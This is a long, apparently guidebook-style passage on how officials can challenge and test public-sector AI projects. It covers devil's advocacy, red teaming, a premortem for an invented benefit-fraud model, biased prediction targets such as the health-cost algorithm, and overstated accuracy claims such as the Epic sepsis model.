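A devil's advocate is a group member whom the leader appoints to argue against the plan. The advocate should get the plan and its assumptions before the meeting, present the case against them, and hear the group's answer before the group decides. Dialectical inquiry is a related method in which someone also builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise past research as showing that groups perform better with either method than with unchallenged expert advice.

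The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that an appointed critic is a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), an extract from her book, describes an experiment comparing the two. Each participant favoured a low compensation award and read prewritten messages that seemed to come from other group members. In some groups, one member argued for a high award. Participants learned either that this was the person's true opinion or that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, so any difference in the participants' thinking must have come from what they believed about the speaker.

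Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that a devil's advocate in an earlier study mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. In their own experiment, they counted and rated the solutions people proposed. Real dissent produced better results than role-play, even when participants knew the advocate agreed with the position he or she was arguing. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that it is hard to argue with someone who is pretending.

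These findings are consistent with the research that Valacich and Schwenk summarise, because an appointed critic can be better than no critic and still be worse than a sincere one. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) suggests that appointed critics and sincere dissent can also work together. It examines escalation, the habit of putting more money into a failing choice, in groups of three whose members had either the same initial preference or different ones. Escalation fell in groups that had both differing preferences and an appointed devil's advocate.

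A leader should find out who has doubts before appointing anyone to argue against the plan. Hallsworth and colleagues propose an anonymous online form that people fill in before and after the discussion. If the form reveals a doubter who is willing to speak, that person should present the case against the plan. If it reveals none, it is still worth appointing someone, but the leader shouldn't treat a weak argument as evidence that the plan is sound.

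### What a red team can establish

A red team looks for weaknesses in a plan or system, often by acting as an opponent. In AI, the term now usually means people or programs that try to make a finished model misbehave. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that this testing comes too late and covers too little. They want red teams to start when someone first proposes a system, by asking whether it needs AI at all and how people might manipulate it. The teams would later examine its design, data, launch and eventual retirement. Such a team needs lawyers, policy staff and people who know the field as well as engineers.

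Outsiders have no stake in approval, but teams tend to dismiss their criticism. Hallsworth and colleagues therefore recommend a "collaborative red team", in which part of the policy team splits off to criticise the plan while the team is still developing it. However, its members may share the sponsor's hopes. A sensible compromise is to use insiders early, while the plan is still easy to change, and outsiders before approval.

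A red team's failure to find faults is weak evidence that a system is safe. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that red teams often miss faults, particularly when they have little access or few resources. The results also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they make and what tools the model can use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes red teaming as an effective way to find vulnerabilities but says limited access and transparency often hinder it.

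By Bayes' rule, a clean red-team result lowers the chance of a serious fault more when the team is better at finding such faults. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of a serious fault, and the red team would find such a fault half the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.80), or about 11%. It would fall only to about 17% if the team could find one such fault in five, and to 2.4% if it could find nine in ten.

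The £50,000 check from the earlier example pays for itself when the chance of a fault exceeds 6.25%, if it catches 80% of the faults the red team misses. A sponsor who thinks the red team finds nine faults in ten will skip the check, which is a mistake if the team really finds only half. Sponsors can estimate the true rate by planting known faults and counting how many the red team finds, though planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

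### A premortem for a benefit-fraud model

In an invented example, a ministry wants a model to choose 1,000 benefit claims a month for its investigators to check. Before signing the contract, the ministry gathers the project manager, two developers, two investigators, a payments official, a database specialist, a lawyer and a welfare adviser from outside the ministry. The facilitator asks them to imagine that it is two years later and the minister has just withdrawn the model and apologised to claimants. Each person writes down the three things the ministry most likely did, or failed to do, that led to this. The group then merges the 27 answers into five causes.

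| Imagined cause | Test | Owner | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned whom investigators used to suspect, not who commits fraud | Investigators check 1,000 claims chosen by the model and 1,000 chosen at random, without knowing which are which | Head of analysis | At least 60 frauds among the model's claims, and three times as many as among the random ones |
| Payments stopped as soon as the model flagged a claim | Staff run 200 flagged dummy claims through a copy of the payment system | Head of payments | No payment stops without an official's decision |
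| Investigators trusted the score and stopped looking for themselves | The ministry mixes 50 old claims known to be honest, with false high scores, into a practice caseload | Head of investigations | Investigators wrongly call no more than 2 of them fraudulent |
| The model kept flagging honest people whose pay changes every month | Analysts compare how often it flags honest claimants with varying pay and with steady pay | Director of benefits policy | The rate for varying pay is at most 1.25 times the rate for steady pay |
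| Checks took too long, and claimants waited months for a decision | Investigators time 100 checks of flagged claims | Operations manager | An average of 3 hours or less |

Each threshold should come from something the ministry needs. For example, 25 investigators with 120 hours each a month have 3,000 hours, enough to spend 3 hours on each of 1,000 claims. At £40 an hour, each check costs £120. If each fraud they find saves £2,000, the checks break even when 6% of the claims, or 60 in 1,000, are fraudulent. The limit of 1.25 is instead a judgment about fairness, which the director should have to defend publicly.

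A test also has to be large enough that a bad system would probably fail it. Suppose investigators would wrongly call 10% of the planted honest claims fraudulent, and that their errors are independent. They would still pass the test of 50 claims about 11% of the time. With only ten planted claims and no errors allowed, they would pass about 35% of the time.

Most of these tests need a working model, which doesn't exist when the premortem happens. The ministry should write the tests into the contract and make part of the supplier's payment depend on passing the ones it can influence. The ministry should also decide in advance what happens if a test fails. If flagged payments stop automatically, the ministry can delay the launch and fix the software. If the model finds fraud no more often than random selection does, the ministry should cancel it. Someone other than the project manager should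 make that decision.

### A list that changes nothing

The same premortem could easily have produced this entry in a risk register: "Staff may rely too much on the score. Likelihood: medium. Response: provide training. Owner: project board." The entry names a real danger. But it includes no test of whether the training worked, and no single person would have to act if it failed, so raising the problem would not delay the launch.

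Writing down responses can bring the optimism back. Collins reports that in the flu-plan experiment, confidence rose most in the premortem group once people had thought of solutions. Some recovery in confidence is reasonable if the solutions are good, but at that point they were only ideas. A team that fills in its mitigation scores straight after a premortem may count work it hasn't done, and so reduce the percentage adjustment to its forecast too early.

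Majumdar and colleagues make a similar complaint about red teams. They call the exercise "performative" unless the organisation tracks the problems the red team finds, fixes the important ones and checks that the fixes haven't caused new problems. They don't expect the organisation to fix everything. A ministry may reasonably accept a small risk, as long as a named official records the reason.

An approver can check whether a premortem changed the plan by comparing the version from the day before with the version a month later. If the budget, design and launch date are the same, the approver should ask which test could still stop the launch and who has the authority to stop it.

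## Checking what the data measure

One fear in the ministry's premortem was that its model would learn whom investigators used to suspect rather than who commits fraud. The ministry can investigate this in the old case records before anyone builds a model. It has to establish the records' measurement validity, which is how well a recorded quantity reflects what people want to know. The most important quantity is the target variable, the outcome a model learns to predict. If the target is a poor proxy for the real goal, a model can predict it accurately and still direct help or suspicion at the wrong people.

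### Why data seem objective

A database shows few signs of anyone's judgement, because its entries are numbers or fixed categories that all seem to come from the same rule. Readers can more easily suspect prejudice in a caseworker's written opinion, since they can see that a person wrote it.

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials often turn to numbers because outsiders distrust them. The US Army Corps of Engineers developed strict rules for cost-benefit analysis while rival agencies, railways and electricity companies were attacking its projects. French state engineers were more secure and could rely more on their own judgement. Porter called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". If he is right, an agency accused of unfair decisions has a reason to buy a scoring system even if its scores are poor.

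In *Objectivity* (2007), Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison described a similar ideal in nineteenth-century science, which they called mechanical objectivity, the attempt to let instruments record nature without human interference. The physicist Arthur Worthington spent years drawing the splashes of falling drops by eye, and he drew them as symmetrical. His photographs in 1894 showed that they were irregular. The camera corrected a real error, but Worthington still chose what to photograph and when.

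In *Critical Questions for Big Data*, boyd and Crawford (2012) point out that people who prepare social media data have to decide which attributes to count and which to ignore. They think people overlook these choices because large datasets have an "aura of truth, objectivity, and accuracy".

Teams make further choices when they build the model. *Machine learning and the myth of neutral decision making* (Manley, 2020) describes a risk tool that police in Durham, England, developed with the University of Cambridge. Its designers gave more weight to "dangerous errors", such as releasing someone who then commits a violent offence, than to "cautious errors", such as refusing bail to someone harmless. The tool therefore makes about twice as many cautious errors as dangerous ones. Another team could have chosen a different balance using the same records. Manley recommends that designers state and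 justify these weights, even when they are equal.

It is debatable how many people think data are objective. Project DISCO's *Why Nobody Said Big Data Is Truth* called the idea a straw man after Crawford criticised it in a talk. Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, came close to endorsing it in 2008 when he wrote that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves". But people can be enthusiastic about data without thinking they are objective. In *The Pulse of the Planet*, for example, Cukier (2025) welcomes the rapid growth of economic data and also urges economists to rethink what they choose to record.

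A more common belief may be that data will make decisions fairer than people can. *The Tyranny of Data* (2016) describes the turn to algorithms as a search for objectivity prompted by the limits of human decisions. *Precision justice* (Boenig-Liptsin, 2025) traces this hope to the United States in the 1970s and examines a recent example, the model that calculated British exam grades during the Covid-19 pandemic.

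### Whether people see algorithms as impartial

Experiments on this question seem to conflict. Andrea Bonezzi and Massimiliano Ostinelli reported in 2021 that people were less likely to see bias in a decision that disadvantaged women or a racial group if an algorithm had made it. But David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon reported in 2020 that people thought personnel decisions were less fair when an algorithm made them than when a manager made the same decisions.

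Both teams traced their results to the belief that an algorithm ignores individual circumstances. Someone worried about prejudice may welcome that, but someone with unusual circumstances may resent it. Perceived fairness also depends on the task. In a 2018 experiment by Min Kyung Lee, people rated algorithms as fair as managers at scheduling and assigning work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating staff.

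There is less evidence on officials. In a Dutch experiment, 1,345 civil servants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. The experiment measured whether they deferred to the algorithm, not whether they thought it impartial. It also took place soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used to check childcare benefits, which may have made them warier.

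An approver can't assume that colleagues trust data too much. But if people are slower to see bias in an algorithm's decisions than in a person's, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a system is fair.

### Who recorded the data, and who is missing

Before a team trains a model, the sponsor should get answers to five questions:

1. Who recorded the data, and for what purpose?
2. Who is missing?
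3. What does the target variable stand for?
4. Did past decisions shape it?
5. Did its meaning change over time?

Agencies collect most of their data to run a service, such as paying a bill or closing a case. Staff usually record the fields they need for that purpose more carefully than the rest. Problems arise when someone reuses the data for another purpose. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, used annual income figures from the tax office to estimate what people had earned each fortnight.

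The people who fill in the forms can explain what the database doesn't show, such as which code they pick when none fits. The sponsor should also ask them when they fill in each field, because a field completed after the outcome is known can cause data leakage. Someone also chose which records to hand over, and *The pitfalls promises and challenges of data* warns of data that a collector or analyst has selected to suit a predetermined conclusion.

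A large dataset can still leave people out. In *Why Big Data Is Not Truth*, Hardy reports a talk in which Crawford discussed more than 20 million Twitter messages about Hurricane Sandy, which hit the US in 2012. She called them "very privileged urban stories".

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. Suppose 8,000 of a housing office's 10,000 tenants use its website, and 10% of those users are struggling to pay their rent, compared with 30% of the 2,000 who don't use it. The rate among all tenants is 14%, but the website's records will show 10% however many years the office collects them. A random sample of 500 tenants would give about 14%, with a margin of error of three percentage points. The smaller dataset is more accurate because every tenant has the same chance of being in it.

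### A health programme that used cost to measure need

Even complete and careful records can measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind assessed about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, the tool automatically selected patients with risk scores in the top 3%, and doctors considered the rest of the top 45%.

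The programme was for patients with complex health needs, but the tool predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Predicting cost seemed reasonable because sicker patients usually cost more, insurers already record costs, and the programme was partly meant to save money. The tool did not use race as an input, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

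Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease than white patients with the same score.

The scores were misleading because Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than that of other patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so the likely causes were other obstacles, such as poor transport, inflexible jobs, and worse treatment by doctors or less trust in them. A model that predicted costs accurately was bound to underestimate Black patients' needs.

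To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model can only predict, so no real model achieved that figure. The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method but a different target for each, and found smaller differences.

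| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching the prediction target from total cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group. The group then accounted for about 40% more of the chronic illness but about 27% less of the cost. A hospital's preferred target might therefore depend on whether it mainly wants to save money or treat the sickest patients.

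Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that could be due to chance. If the hospital had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, 26.9% of those enrolled would have been Black.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers agreed to work unpaid with the company on a better version. New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the tool, asking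 it to show that the tool didn't discriminate or to stop using it.

Other teams may be able to spot a distorted target with much less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method called AEquity, which compared the same three targets using data from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. But its developers already knew which target was biased, and the method can only compare recorded outcomes.

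### When more information makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that adding inputs to a model trained on a flawed target can make its predictions worse. A team without a better target may therefore be wrong to hope that more inputs will compensate.

Suppose Adam and Ben were each arrested twice last year. Adam lives where police detect 20% of offences, so he probably committed about 10. Ben lives where they detect 10%, so he probably committed about 20. If the average is 4 offences a year and both men move halfway towards it next year, Adam will commit 7 and Ben 12. Adam can then expect 1.4 arrests (20% of 7) and Ben 1.2 (10% of 12). A model that uses where they live will correctly give Adam the higher risk of arrest, although Ben will commit more offences. A model that doesn't use it will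 rate them equally, which is closer to the truth about their offending.

A team should leave out an input if, with the other inputs held equal, it raises the predicted proxy but is associated with a lower true outcome, or the reverse. If the proxy differs from the truth only by random error, extra inputs generally help. But applying this rule requires some knowledge of the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had records of 25,918 people arrested for serious offences in an American county, but no record of undetected crime, so they simulated it. Adding the neighbourhood as an input improved the predictions under some assumptions about crime there but not under others.

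The researchers ran a firmer test on a privacy-protected version of Obermeyer's data, which included patients' illnesses. They trained two models to predict cost, one with every input and one without past costs and demographic details. The model with fewer inputs selected more patients with at least three chronic illnesses, whatever the size of the programme. It also selected more Black patients.

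### When patrols follow the records

An agency's earlier decisions can create the pattern that its model later finds. Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 1,000 offences a year, and each police patrol detects 1% of the offences in its district. If the police assign 20 patrols to North and 10 to South, they will record 200 offences in North and 100 in South.

A model trained on these records will forecast twice as much crime in North as in South. If the police divide their patrols accordingly, they will again send 20 to North and 10 to South, and again record 200 and 100 offences. An auditor who checks the forecast against the records each year will find no error, although the districts have the same amount of crime.

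Under these assumptions, the ratio of North's records to South's changes each year as follows:

next year's ratio = this year's ratio × (North's offences ÷ South's offences)

If the districts have equal crime, any starting ratio persists. If North has 10% more crime, a ratio of 2 grows to 2.2 after one year and about 5.2 after ten. The model correctly identifies the district with more crime but greatly exaggerates the difference.

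Information that doesn't depend on patrols can break the loop. Suppose victims in each district also report 300 offences that patrols would not have found. The first year's records are then 500 and 400, a ratio of 1.25. If patrols follow those records, the ratio falls to 1.08 the next year and 1.03 the year after. Victims' reports are also incomplete, because people who distrust the police report less.

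The type of crime may explain why the evidence on real policing is mixed. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. But a randomised trial in Los Angeles found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when police followed an algorithm and days when they followed human analysts. The trial concerned burglary and car theft, which victims usually report, while police mostly find drug offences by looking for them. The trial also compared the algorithm only with analysts, so both could have been equally biased.

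A police force can test for the loop by sending 15 patrols to each district for a while. In the example, it would record offences at the same rate in both, and the apparent difference would disappear. The force can also compare its records with an independent measure. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite researchers who used mobile phone movements to estimate actual speeding, and found that it only partly explained why the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods. For the ministry's fraud model, the 1,000 randomly chosen claims in its premortem test would serve the same purpose.

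### When a record changes its meaning

A data field can keep its name while what it records changes. A new law may widen the definition of homelessness, or a new form may list "suspected error" under "fraud". Data from private companies are especially unstable. *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution* (2015) notes that advertisements influence what users do and that companies change their search algorithms, so an analysis may not give the same result twice. At one point in the 2012–13 flu season, Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from searches, predicted more than twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as official figures showed.

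Long records make it easier to find problems with what the data measure. Vydra and Klievink argue that a sudden rise in an indicator means little unless analysts can see what happened after earlier rises. They report that the Bank of England decided against using big data because the records didn't go back far enough.

Old records help only if analysts know when the category definitions changed. The simplest check is to plot the monthly number of entries in each category and ask experienced staff about every jump. If recorded fraud doubled in the month a new form was introduced, the form is a more likely explanation than a real increase in fraud. The team can then recode the older cases or leave them out.

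### When imperfect data are good enough

Rejecting every flawed dataset would often leave people to decide by unaided judgement, which is also flawed. Manley says that, in the limited research available, machine learning is less biased than human decision-makers, though still far from free of bias.

A weak proxy can still be useful, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with a recorded outcome, and that outcome has a correlation of 0.5 with true need. If the scores are related to need only through the recorded outcome, their correlation with need is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. The model would do better than caseworkers whose ratings have a correlation of 0.2 with need, and it would keep that advantage until the recorded outcome's correlation with need fell to 0.25.

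That argument holds only if the proxy's errors don't fall mainly on one group. Cost was a fairly good measure of health overall, but the average hid its effect on Black patients. The sponsor should get a better measure for a small random sample, for example by having nurses assess 500 patients in person. The team can then compare the model and current practice with the nurses' findings, overall and for each group.

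Records can also expose bias that would stay hidden in a doctor's unwritten impressions. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the tool's bias because the hospital's data linked each patient's score to costs, illnesses and race. If the hospital had deleted race to seem neutral, the tool would have made the same predictions, because it didn't use race, but the bias would have been much harder to find. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) adds that removing ethnic origin from a model's inputs may not remove bias, because other inputs, such as previous offences, can reflect biased policing.

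Records can reveal bias only if they include the decision, each person's group, and an outcome that the decision-maker didn't create. In the policing example, arrest records alone don't provide such an outcome, because the police decided where to look.

In *Revisiting Big Data Optimism*, Mahajan and Helbing argue that bias, measurement error and over-reliance on prediction can make results unfair even when the aim was efficiency. Their 2025 version called for "a more balanced approach to big data". The 2026 journal version calls for a "fundamental reorientation" away from short-term optimisation, and for the public to help oversee or even create algorithmic systems.

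The health programme supports their warning, because an efficient prediction of cost produced an unfair result. It gives less support for moving away from optimisation, since a better target removed most of the disparity while the rest of the method stayed the same. The public could still help choose that target, because patients who can't get time off work to see a doctor know that low spending doesn't mean good health.

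### Writing the answers down

Staff who know a dataset's faults eventually leave, so the team needs a written record. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a document like the data sheet for an electronic component. This datasheet would explain why someone created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, which uses suit it and who maintains it. A small study by Karen Boyd in 2021 found that datasheets helped machine-learning engineers notice ethical problems in training data, but it didn't test whether the finished systems were better.

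Documentation may also help a sound project win support. Vydra and Klievink cite research in which some politicians were more receptive to evidence from big data if they understood how the data were gathered and from whom.

For the ministry's fraud records, an invented datasheet might include these entries:

| Question | What the ministry finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Who recorded the data, and why? | Investigators, who must close 40 cases a month | Rereads 200 case files to see whether the recorded results are right |
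| Who is missing? | The 97% of claimants whom nobody has investigated | Investigates a random sample |
| What does the target stand for? | "Overpayment", which includes honest mistakes and the ministry's own errors | Separates proven fraud from error |
| Did past decisions shape it? | Half the cases come from one region's campaign against undeclared partners | Tests the model separately in other regions |
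| Did its meaning change? | A 2023 rule raised the amount that claimants may earn | Recodes the older cases under the new rule |

A datasheet can be as optimistic as any other part of a proposal. A team that wants approval may write "some under-reporting possible" where the honest entry is "97% of claimants never investigated". Before accepting the datasheet, the approver should ask for numbers and have an investigator who enters the data read it. If the ministry can't afford to investigate a random sample, the datasheet should state that the model predicts what investigators have found in the past, and the business case shouldn't describe the model as predicting fraud.

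## Testing claims of accuracy

A model trained on sound records can still look more accurate in its developer's tests than it will be in use, even if nobody cheats. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* that developers who get a bad score for their own method will look for a bug, but may accept a bad score for a rival method without checking. They examined methods for cleaning up DNA data and found that papers introducing a new method ranked it above an older one in 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%). When people who had developed neither method compared the same pairs, the newer one still won most of the comparisons, but only 64.3% of them.

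Developers may get optimistic results for a new method without favouring it, simply because they test it on the kind of data they know best. In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) took two pairs of methods and tested each method using the data sets, competing methods and performance measures that the other's developers had chosen. Three of the four did worse than in their original tests, mainly because the data sets were different.

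### Data leakage

Developers usually split past cases into a training set for training the model and a test set for measuring its accuracy. Data leakage occurs when either set contains information that will not be available in real use. Suppose the ministry's fraud records include a field for the repayment plan, which staff fill in only after proving fraud. If they have filled it in for 150 of 200 frauds, a rule based on that field alone will catch 75% of the frauds in the old records with no false alarms, but it will catch none among new claims because the field is still empty.

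*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) describes eight types of leakage. Some arise because the developer never properly separated the training and test sets. For example, the same record may appear in both, or the developer may have used all the cases to choose the model's inputs before splitting the data. Another type arises when the model uses a field like the repayment plan. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. In other cases, the people in the test set differ from those the model is for. Some researchers trained and tested a model on tissue images from the same patients, then claimed that it would work on new patients. Others tested a model for diagnosing autism without borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

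Once staff have said when they fill in each field, the team can remove the fields that staff complete after the decision. The team should split the records into training and test sets before doing anything else to them, keep all of one person's claims in the same set, and test on later claims than it trained on. If the model's predictions depend mostly on one input, someone who enters the data should explain why.

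The problem is widespread in research. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, the web page where Kapoor and Narayanan update their survey, lists 41 papers as of May 2024 that found such errors in 648 studies across 30 fields. The total doesn't give a rate, because the 41 papers differ greatly in what they examined. One found problems in 156 of 171 legal studies, another in 18 of 122 brain-imaging studies. The counts also depend on judgement. The 2022 version listed all 62 studies in a review of radiology as affected, while the current one lists 16. But in AI as Normal Technology's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think the total is far too low, because researchers who look for leakage systematically often find it in most of the studies they sample.

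Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that predict civil wars. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four had leakage, and once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it, the complex models were not substantively better. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports a similar result from using a language model to check the work of AI research agents. The checker's judgments about whether there was leakage were correct 45.5% of the time when it had only the agents' paper, and 80% of the time when it also had their code and logs. An approver should therefore ask a supplier for the code and logs as well as the report.

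### Trying many models

A developer who tries many models and reports the best one will overstate its accuracy, for the same reason that a sponsor who picks the highest of several estimates will be disappointed. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, measured this by shuffling the diagnoses in two sets of cancer data so that the patients' genes could no longer predict them. They then tried 124 variants of ten standard methods. Even so, the lowest error rate was typically 31% in the colon cancer data and 41% in the prostate cancer data. How impressive these rates look depends on how common each diagnosis is, because always guessing the more common one can be right more than half the time.

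The size of the test set matters too. Suppose a team tries 20 useless models on 100 cases, half of them fraudulent. Each model is right about 50% of the time, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average. It would score about 51% on average if the team used 10,000 cases.

Tuning on the test set is a less obvious version of the same mistake. The developer tests a model, changes a setting, tests again and keeps whatever scores better. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) warns that repeated use of one test set can fit a model to that set's random quirks. In cross-validation, the developer divides the data into, say, ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. The reported accuracy will still be too high if it comes from the same scores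 the developer used to choose the settings.

In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) tested a remedy called nested cross-validation. The team chooses the settings in an inner round, then measures accuracy in an outer round on cases that the inner round never used. If each round splits its data into ten parts, the team has to train each candidate about 100 times instead of ten.

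A team can also repeat Boulesteix and Strobl's experiment on its own data by shuffling the outcomes and rerunning the whole process. If the selected model still looks accurate, the process is inflating its results. This test won't expose a field like the repayment plan, because shuffling breaks the field's link with fraud.

### Weak baselines

A model can look good because its developer compared it with a poor alternative. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed articles that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of 76 articles that reported beating a standard method, 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline. Some had compared the speed of a machine learning model with that of a more precise standard calculation. But the standard method also runs faster at lower precision, so the reported speedup may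 come from the difference in precision. Others had chosen an inefficient standard method for the comparison.

McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons, mostly from highly cited articles, with stronger baselines. The standard method performed better in seven of them. In the full review, articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

For a public agency, the baseline should include both current practice and the best simple rule, like the one-column ranking of tenants in Allegheny County. The team that built the model has little reason to work hard on the baseline, so someone else should build it, with the same data and a reasonable amount of time.

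### Choosing a flattering measure

If 200 of 10,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, a system that never flags a claim classifies 98% of them correctly. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure for rare events. Researchers often use the area under the curve (AUC) instead, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random case with the outcome than to a random case without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

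People can game this measure too. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) collected 306,888 AUC values from medical abstracts for *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*. More values than expected were just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which researchers often treat as the thresholds for a fair, good or excellent model, and fewer than expected were just below. Researchers can get past a threshold by dropping patients who are hard to predict, trying other ways to fill in missing data, or rounding up. The pattern also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, a journal that welcomes negative results, so journals' preference for positive results probably doesn't explain all of it. The pattern can't show which individual results are inflated.

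A developer makes other choices besides the measure. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021), Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting patients' survival. They varied the data sets, the measure, the treatment of failed runs and the way of combining results, which gave 288 defensible analyses. Twelve of the 13 methods came first or second in at least one analysis, and ten came last or nearly last in another. The measure and the data sets made the most difference. An approver should therefore choose the measure before seeing any results, and base it on the decision staff will make.

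### How many flagged claims are fraudulent

Investigators need to know what share of flagged claims are fraudulent. That share depends on sensitivity (the share of fraudulent claims that the system flags), specificity (the share of honest claims that it does not flag) and the base rate (the share of all claims that are fraudulent).

share of flags that are right = frauds flagged ÷ (frauds flagged + honest claims flagged)

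Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% in its supplier's test, but these fall to 60% and 90% in use. The table shows the results for 10,000 claims, 200 of them fraudulent.

| | Supplier's test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 180 | 120 |
| Honest claims flagged | 490 | 980 |
| All flagged claims | 670 | 1,100 |
| Share of flagged claims that are fraudulent | 27% | 11% |
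| Frauds missed | 20 | 80 |

Even in the supplier's test, nearly three in four flagged claimants are honest, because there are 49 honest claims for every fraud. A supplier can hide this by testing on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims. With 5,000 of each, the same system would flag 4,500 frauds and 250 honest claims, so 95% of its flags would be right.

A system can be useful even when this share is low. By the ministry's figures, each check costs £120 and each fraud found saves £2,000. At the tested accuracy, the system would therefore save £279,600 more than the checks cost, and at the lower accuracy £108,000 more. But at the lower accuracy it would also put twice as many honest people under investigation, and the calculation doesn't include the effect on them.

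### The Epic sepsis model

External validation means testing a model on people, places or periods other than those it was built on, preferably by someone other than its developer. A well-known example concerns a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, an American health software company, released the model in 2018 to score each hospital patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

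In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%), although it issued alerts in 6,971 stays (18% of the total). Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Of the patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7%) whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics.

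The gap came largely from what the model was trained to predict. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when doctors would recognise sepsis. It also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's existing suspicion could raise the score. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

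Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the Michigan study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it didn't use the definition of sepsis that mattered to patients.

### Tests of the second version

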